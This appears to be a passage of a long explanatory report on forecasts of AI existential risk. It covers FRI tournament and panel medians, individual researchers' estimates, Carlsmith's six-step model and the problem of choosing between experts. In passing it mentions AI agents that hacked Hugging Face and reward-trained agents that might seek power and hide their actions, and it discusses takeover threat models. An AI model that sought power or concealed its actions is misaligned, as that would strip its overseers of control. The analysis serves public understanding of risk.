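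Another question was whether a developer would try to disable one of its own expensive systems after the system sought power. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant 30%. Under FRI's rules, hacking that an AI does on its own initiative counts as seeking power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 might come close to this, though they were already in a hacking test. Even a clear yes to the question would have moved the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk only to 0.20%, while the median concerned participant's would have moved to 30%.

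Participants' predictions about how they would change their minds were not very stable. FRI asked what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant's probability of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than where they had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps they hadn't decided whether such disasters would be a sign that catastrophe was likely or a warning that would help prevent it.

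### Agreement over a thousand years

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, close to the concerned group's median of 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use powerful AI widely.

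FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The first three rows don't add up to the last because each figure is a separate median.)

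Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long run. How much less depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, less than five times as high for the broader set of outcomes by 2100, and only a third higher for that broader set over a thousand years. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 20 to 27 and then shrinks to 10.

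The agreement also has limited practical value. A disaster in 2300 would leave time for many more generations to prepare than one in 2050. No one has shown skill at forecasting over centuries, since most research on this kind of forecasting covers two years or less.

One of the sceptics' arguments was that AI dangerous enough to kill everyone would not arrive by 2100. AI has since progressed faster than superforecasters predicted. If the sceptics made the same mistake about the later stages, some of the probability they put after 2100 belongs before it, which would raise their estimates for this century. However, the delays they expect from robotics and slow adoption could still happen.

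### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everybody within a few decades, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, and pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

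A concerned participant, whom the report calls Teshi, said that sceptics list the things that have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four things and each thing has an even chance, the chance that all four happen is 1 in 16, or about 6%. The sceptics' method then gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned people's method gives about 94%, although both groups assigned the same probability to everything on their lists.

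It is not obvious which list is right, because the choice depends on what would happen if nobody did anything special, which is close to what the two groups were already arguing about. Sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments and want to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. They cited the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 as a worrying theory that came to little. Concerned participants replied that past cases are a poor guide to something this new. FRI does not know why people prefer one kind of reasoning to the other, but suggests that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

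### A panel that FRI can score

Since 2025, FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so FRI can gradually learn who forecasts AI well.

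The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was about harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. For experts, multiplying 62% by 50% implies roughly a 31% chance of one by then.

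This is a low threshold, since the crash of one airliner could meet it. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts here, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts were more worried. So a forecaster can give a very low estimate of extinction without believing that AI is generally harmless.

FRI also asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It described two possible worlds in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

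| Chance of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In written comments, people agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one reached this scale.

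The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts put it at 10% even when they assumed rapid progress. AI became far more capable in the four years between the two forecasts, so the estimates probably differ because FRI asked different kinds of experts. The tournament included people who study existential risk for a living, while LEAP draws on a wider group that includes economists.

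None of these figures is a forecast of extinction, since a disaster that killed one person in ten would leave more than seven billion alive. The wave also included a question about political power, which gets little attention in the usual surveys. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies only China and Russia as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classified as authoritarian by 2040.

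The tenth wave was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases. Many of the same people may therefore expect large gains from AI and also see a serious risk of catastrophe.

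### When a share of the panel is not a probability

No outside source can settle some of LEAP's questions, so FRI settles them using the panel's own later opinion. One question described scenarios with different levels of AI progress and asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each was closest to reality. FRI at first presented the answers as the probability that each scenario would come true, rather than as forecasts of what panellists would say.

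Two panellists could both answer 25% for rapid progress and mean different things. One is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, so she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The other thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 75% chance that no one will. Only the second panellist's answer is what most readers would understand as a 25% probability of rapid progress.

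This mistake could easily distort estimates of risk. A reader who wanted one overall figure might multiply the 25% by the 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress, do the same for the other scenarios, and add the results. The sum would be meaningless if the 25% was a share of the panel rather than a probability.

In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. These forecasts are about panellists agreeing that AGI exists, and a future panel could be slow to recognise AGI or could announce it too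 early.

### What near-term questions can test

Questions with clear answers avoid this problem, but their exact wording can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models, so anyone who had predicted that governments would soon start restricting powerful AI got no credit, despite arguably being right.

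Near-term questions are best for testing beliefs about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent test results that the median expert in LEAP's fourth wave was substantially underestimating AI progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*). Both groups in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated it.

Near-term questions are much worse at testing beliefs about control. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. FRI can score every forecast once the FBI publishes the actual figure. But a panellist could predict the losses exactly without knowing whether a system much more capable than people would obey them.

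## Individual researchers' estimates and what lies behind them

Survey and panel medians don't show how any one person arrived at a number. Some researchers have published their own estimates, and a few of these reached a very large audience in September 2026.

### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He attached no probability to this, and "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. In later interviews, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* describes, he said that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people. He also said that things "could be out of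 control already" by the end of 2027, which is a date for losing control, not for everyone's death. (He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which matters to people who suspect his motives.)

Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This is his estimate of the chance that all humans die by about September 2036. Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but the number is his own, not the company's. He later said that the risk from today's models is low. He worries about superintelligence that comes from *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI,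 and that arrives faster than researchers had expected, as RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?* reports in Polish.

Summaries of Hubinger's estimate changed it in three ways. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than", although Hubinger had given only a lower limit. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% could honestly give the same limit. Maxwell also added "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not said. That condition changes the estimate from what he expects to happen to what would happen if nobody took precautions. The L.A. Times wrote "this decade" where Hubinger had written "the next decade". If this decade ends with 2029, that leaves a little over three years instead of ten. If the risk were spread evenly over his ten years, only about a third of it would fall in that time.

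On the same day, the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton about the claim. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

These views are consistent. Hinton treats ignorance as a reason to reject very low numbers, since 1% would mean being 99% sure that people will survive the arrival of something smarter than them, but his ignorance gives him no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 30%. A month earlier he had told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). His answer to the BBC therefore supports taking the risk seriously much more than it supports Hubinger's figure.

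### Christiano's one-year and three-year figures

Paul Christiano's statement of 9 September is the most carefully worded of the four. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He says that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, "most people could die", but he does not say that everyone would. Chivers (2026) nevertheless covers his warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

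Christiano's reasoning begins with AI taking over all AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems capable of this within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could easily take from several months to several years. These AI systems would then build better AI researchers, which would build still better ones. If this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Companies also train their AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is not just theoretical.

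His two figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If there is a 4% chance of losing control in the first year and a 15% chance over three, the chance in each of the second and third years, provided that people still have control when it begins, is about 6%:

1 − √(0.85 / 0.96) = 5.9%

Christiano's 15% doesn't make him more pessimistic about extinction than Hubinger, whose estimate is "more than 10%". If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction, Christiano's 15% would imply slightly under a 4% chance of extinction from a loss of control in the next three years. If nearly every takeover killed everyone, it would imply about 14%. Christiano doesn't say which is closer to his view. His deadline is also seven years earlier than Hubinger's, so the numbers wouldn't be comparable even if both men defined the event the same way.

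### Twelve interviews from inside the companies

Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published video interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. In one of them Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. He called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance at about half and compared it to a coin toss, according to Smartmania, a Czech technology site. The reports give no time frame for either estimate.

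Palisade admits that its speakers are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. When Smartmania wrote about the project, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The videos are good evidence that some people with direct experience of the leading companies are very worried and will say so under their own names. They can't show how common such views are, because a DeepMind engineer who thinks the danger is negligible had little reason to volunteer.

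Nanda also said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. So someone can put the risk at 10% or more and still believe that people can change the outcome.

### Eleven estimates

Several well-known figures are hard to trace. Field's survey paper lists Roman Yampolskiy at 99%, which leaves humanity a 1 in 100 chance, while Scribner lists him at 99.99%, which leaves 1 in 10,000. Scribner puts Elon Musk's estimate at around 20%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives it as "as high as 20%", but neither quotes him or specifies the event he meant. The table omits both men because it includes only people whose estimates come from their own writing, interviews or recorded statements, though Nanda's and Irving's figures come from press accounts of their videos.

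| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| William MacAskill, 2025 (old) | AI takeover | None | 1–40% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | More than 10% |
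| Neel Nanda, September 2026 | Human extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Joe Carlsmith, May 2022 (old) | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | 2070 | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 (old) | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, September 2026 | Human extinction | None | About half |
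| David Krueger, January 2026 | Humanity is completely disempowered and goes extinct | None, but assumes the world doesn't change course | "Could be more likely than not" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025 (old) | Everyone dies | None, but assumes somebody builds superintelligence with present methods | Close to certain, no figure |

Only Hinton and Hubinger give estimates of the same event by the same date, and Hinton was answering a question about Hubinger's estimate. Most of the others differ in at least one important way. Amodei's phrase, for instance, could cover a dictatorship or a terrible war in which most people survive. The estimates marked as old predate the 2026 incidents and the latest jump in AI's abilities, and the people who gave them may have changed their minds since.

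The table probably makes researchers as a whole look more worried than they are, because people who consider the risk tiny often refuse to give a number. LeCun says that any guess is a wild one, and Pinker objects to putting a number on the risk, so neither adds a small percentage to lists like this.

Gold (2026), an engineer who builds computing systems for AI, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Christiano would presumably agree with some of this, since he writes that his own figures are "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

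Gold is right about how such numbers sound. But without them, readers have to guess what a phrase like "meaningful risk" means. Christiano uses that phrase in the main text of his statement and gives his figures in a footnote. Without the footnote, one reader might have thought he meant a one-in-a-thousand chance and another a one-in-two chance. A rough number at least lets people see that they disagree, though not why.

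### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith released his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy. The report divides one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability.

Carlsmith considers AI agents with three properties. They can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

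| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the agents in use seek power in harmful ways, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
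| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

This estimate includes outcomes in which people permanently lose power but stay alive, so it is not an estimate of extinction. It excludes everything after 2070 and any disaster in which people deliberately misuse AI that obeys them.

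In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase if he kept the same six steps, because even if the first two were certain, the other four would give only 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have become more pessimistic about whether developers can align these agents, or about what would happen if they failed.

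By the same calculation, someone who after the last few years considers powerful agents almost inevitable, but otherwise agrees with what Carlsmith wrote in 2021, should roughly double his original estimate of 5%. To justify a much higher figure, they would also need a reason to think such agents will be harder to control than he assumed.

### Why his reviewers disagreed by a factor of millions

Carlsmith also published reviews of the report, and many of the reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same event. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave 0.5%. Two other philosophers, David Wallace and Christian Tarsney, gave 2% and 3.5%. Neel Nanda gave 9%, and Nate Soares gave at least 77%.

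These reviewers had all read the same report and were estimating the same event with the same deadline, so differences in definition explain much less of their disagreement than they do among the September statements.

A product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them, so Soares's total of 77% requires at least 77% at every one of the six steps. He must therefore disagree with Carlsmith on each step that Carlsmith puts below 77%. The lowest of these are two at 40%, for how hard it is to build agents that don't seek power and for whether AI power-seeking would end in humanity's defeat. If both of those steps were certain and the rest stayed the same, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to 32%. If the two steps at 65% were certain instead, it would rise only to 12%.

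So Carlsmith and Soares differ mostly over alignment and the outcome of a conflict, and much less over when powerful AI will arrive. The main disputes over Soares's book concern the same two questions. Xing's objections about biology, for example, bear on the fifth step, and the arguments about evolution and training bear on the third.

At the other end, Thorstad's total is about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Timing alone could hardly account for that. If he had accepted Carlsmith's last five figures, he would have needed to give powerful agents only about a 1 in 400,000 chance of becoming possible by 2070. Smaller disagreements at several steps could do it much more easily. Six figures that are each about eight times lower than Carlsmith's would be enough, because multiplying six eights together gives about 262,000. (It would take much less to reach Aschenbrenner's 0.5%: a single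 step at 4% instead of 40%.)

This makes extremely low totals less informative than they look. Someone who gives each of six steps about an 8% chance ends up with a total of one in several million. But if he is badly wrong about several steps for the same reason, perhaps because he underestimates AI in general, those errors multiply too. It is hard to be confident in a figure like 1 in 5 million when reasonable people have given much higher answers at every step.

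Nanda's 9% and the figure of at least 10% that he gave in 2026 cover different events and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that his opinion has stayed the same. The older estimate was for any existential catastrophe of Carlsmith's kind by 2070. The newer one was for extinction, which is a narrower event, but it had no deadline.

### Does dividing a claim make it look unlikely?

Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, and people can raise the same objection to Carlsmith's method. Dividing a claim into steps can go wrong in at least three ways.

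First, people dislike writing down extreme probabilities. Suppose someone's evidence supports 90% at each of six steps, but she writes 80% because it sounds more modest. Multiplying the six steps then gives 26% instead of 53%, so a small understatement at each step roughly halves her final estimate.

Second, people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that two steps each have a 50% chance when considered on their own, but that both depend on whether alignment is hard. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. With hard and easy equally likely, the probability that both steps happen is:

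0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

Each probability in Carlsmith's list should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI agents have caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, then AI is powerful and alignment has gone badly, so the chance of humanity losing power should be higher than the chance one would give today. Someone who multiplies two 50% estimates without this adjustment gets 25%, which is probably too low.

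Third, a list of necessary steps can leave out other routes to the same outcome. A few reckless developers might build dangerous agents even if most had no strong incentive to. The probability of catastrophe would then be higher than the product of the listed probabilities, even if each of them were right.

One reply is that people make these mistakes when filling in the list of steps, and that estimating the overall probability in one go leads to other mistakes. Stories often seem more convincing when they have more detail, although each added detail makes them less likely to be true. Multiplying the probabilities forces people to notice this. Carlsmith also asks for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps are true, which is the right way to deal with the second problem if people actually do it.

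The reply seems right about the method, but it doesn't show that any particular set of numbers is free of the bias. A reader can test for the bias by estimating several steps as one. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth figures multiply to 10.4%, so they imply that if people can build powerful agents and have strong incentives to do so, there is about a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses power to them by this route. If the reader's direct estimate of that chance is 25%, her total becomes 0.52 × 0.25 × 0.95, or about 12%, instead of 5%. She then has to work out whether her direct estimate is too high or the separate figures are too low.

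Growiec and Prettner's tree has only four branchings and adds together two routes to doom, so an extra branching doesn't always make the total smaller. A person who knows nothing and assigns a probability of one half at every step gets about 19% from their tree, but 1 in 64, or 1.6%, from Carlsmith's six steps. The two schemes define the catastrophe somewhat differently, but she has no opinion about either definition, so her answer depends entirely on how somebody else divided up the question.

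## Why the usual tests of expertise do not settle the matter

Few people have time to work through the arguments about AI, so most have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. The problem is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to choose between experts who disagree. You can judge the question yourself, or you can judge the experts. The first is unpromising when they know far more than you do, so Goldman looks for signs that one expert is more reliable than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence, all of which work fairly well for the question of whether people are warming the planet.

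| Test | What the novice looks for | Climate science |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Who can answer the other side's points | Scientists have long had answers to the common objections |
| Numbers | How many other experts agree, and how independently | Nearly all agree, using separate evidence from thermometers, satellites, oceans and ice |
| Credentials | Whom other experts regard as qualified | The field has its own training, journals and standards |
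| Interests | Who gains from being believed | Even scientists at the oil company Exxon predicted the warming |
| Track record | Who has been right before | Models since the 1970s have predicted global temperature fairly well |

These tests support the central claim of climate science much better than they support any particular forecast of the damage or any policy. But they all support that claim, so a novice doesn't have to decide which test matters most, as she does with AI, where the tests give conflicting results.

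### Fluent arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only specialists can check it and *exoteric* if outsiders can too. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but hardly anyone can check a claim about what goals training would give a system nobody has built.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions, not morality. A listener therefore can't settle the matter by siding with the people who share her values.

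An outsider can still watch how the experts argue. If one of them rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because coaching can make a witness seem better informed than they really are.

Gowers describes big disputes as having layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to people immediately, the next is the standard answers to them, then the replies to those answers, and so on. People who deny climate change often use a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone can find in seconds. Gowers thinks his own early objections to AI risk were like this. He recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 that was never released, and he suspects the main reason is that he had little to offer beyond bottom-layer arguments.

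A listener to that recording could fairly have concluded that Yudkowsky knew the subject better, but not that he was right, because better-prepared critics, such as MacAskill, have replies to his replies. When both sides can keep answering each other, the listener has to judge the disputed premises herself, which she was trying to avoid.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how one well-presented case can shift an audience's estimates. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range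 to the 60–80% range.

| Familiarity with the arguments, by their own account | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.)

People who knew a little also gained the most confidence, about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have been less able to notice what was missing from the case. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The 20% in the expert row is also only two people.

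The sample was also self-selected, since people had chosen to attend a talk on Soares's book, and only about half completed both surveys. Some may have felt they ought to give higher answers after listening to Soares. Soares wrote the study with Kestin, so he helped to measure his own persuasiveness. No second speaker argued the opposite case, so nobody knows whether an equally fluent sceptic could have moved the same people back.

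### A leader and a hundred followers

It seems natural to go with the larger number of experts, but Goldman shows that extra supporters sometimes add nothing. His argument uses the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. When an expert says that something is true, the ratio is:

chance she would say so if it were true / chance she would say so if it were false

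Suppose these chances are 80% and 40%, so the ratio is 2. A novice who had given the claim a 50% chance of being true should now put the odds at 2 to 1 in its favour, which is a chance of about 67%.

Now suppose that the expert has a hundred followers who believe whatever she believes. Once she has spoken, each of them is certain to agree with her, whether the claim is true or false. Each follower's ratio is therefore 1, and the total is:

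2 × 1¹⁰⁰ = 2

After hearing from 101 people, the novice should still be 67% confident. This holds even if the followers sometimes disagree with the leader. If each agrees with her 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1.

If ten experts reached the same view independently, each with a ratio of 2, their agreement would give odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A colleague who checks the leader's reasoning for mistakes falls in between. Suppose he would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 60% if she were wrong. His agreement then has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the novice's confidence from 67% to 75%.

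Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but their views were only partly independent of one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a study in which Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community has close-knit networks, shares jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further and claim that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

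Sceptics also draw on each other's work. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and uses the same forecasting tournament as they do to show how widely estimates vary. Her article may be right, but it isn't fully independent of theirs as evidence. Future forecasts may not be independent either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to start from the medians that earlier tournaments published, so later agreement might only show that forecasters had read those results.

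A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent. As Goldman says, creationism would not become more credible than evolutionary science if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists. But to apply this to AI, a novice would have to know how each researcher formed their opinion. Many of these researchers have read the same papers and worked for the same few companies.

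Outsiders who check the arguments for themselves provide some of the missing independence. Gowers, for example, began as a doubter and has no career in AI to protect. But he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, so his example supports taking the danger seriously without supporting any particular estimate.

### Which experts are the relevant ones

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that people who build AI are often the wrong experts on its safety, just as knowing everything about cement doesn't make someone an expert on where to put emergency exits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many people who build AI are unfamiliar with basic ideas from safety research. But the same argument applies to safety researchers, who may not know much about viruses, missiles or how governments behave in a crisis.

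| Relevant expertise | What these experts tend to think | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Time spent studying the risk |
| AI safety | Median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Distance, since many entered the field because they were worried |
| Forecasting | Median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 | Technical knowledge, and a record on distant events |
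| Biology or nuclear security | Particular routes to extinction are harder than they sound | Experience of anything more capable than a human attacker |
| History of technology | Societies adapt, and predicted apocalypses don't arrive | A past case of machines that could outthink people |

The first three figures are for different events and periods, but the answer still depends heavily on which kind of expert is asked. The specialists in the fourth row do not always offer simple reassurance either. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards. They added that this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision to launch.

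Ideally, a novice would consult people who know both AI and the fields where it might do harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, says such people are scarce and superforecasters are only a partial substitute. She could also combine different experts' answers, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give technical knowledge relative to forecasting skill.

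The linguist Emily Bender objects to how the news media choose their experts, and in the British magazine Prospect she calls for "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies. The magazine complains that journalists believe people in the industry too readily and ignore its critics or treat them as mere sceptics. Consulting experts from more fields would probably reveal neglected problems, but it wouldn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to use.

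Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what other specialists make of it. In the strong sense, an expert also knows many of the right answers. An astronomer is an expert on eclipses in both senses. Plenty of people are experts on AI extinction in the weak sense, but nobody has been able to show that these people are experts in the strong sense. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi also cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

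### Who gains from being believed

Interests can distort even careful research. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert without such an interest over one who has it.

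People on both sides of the AI dispute have interests. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Gulf News that extinction scenarios help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects that some speakers use these scenarios partly as marketing, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

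Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings about AI risk would be very bad marketing. Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, which could hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The article also points out that a whistleblower can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers.

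Reassurance can also be profitable, because it helps companies sell products and avoid regulation. LeCun, for example, runs an AI company, and Hanania's article on which experts to trust carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers.

Some people have made personal sacrifices to speak out. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

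The likelihood ratio also shows why a bad motive can't refute a claim. Suppose a company would warn about its technology whether or not the technology was dangerous. Its warning then has a ratio of 1, so it should not change a novice's view. If she decides that the danger must be imaginary because the warning was hype, she is treating worthless evidence as evidence against the danger.

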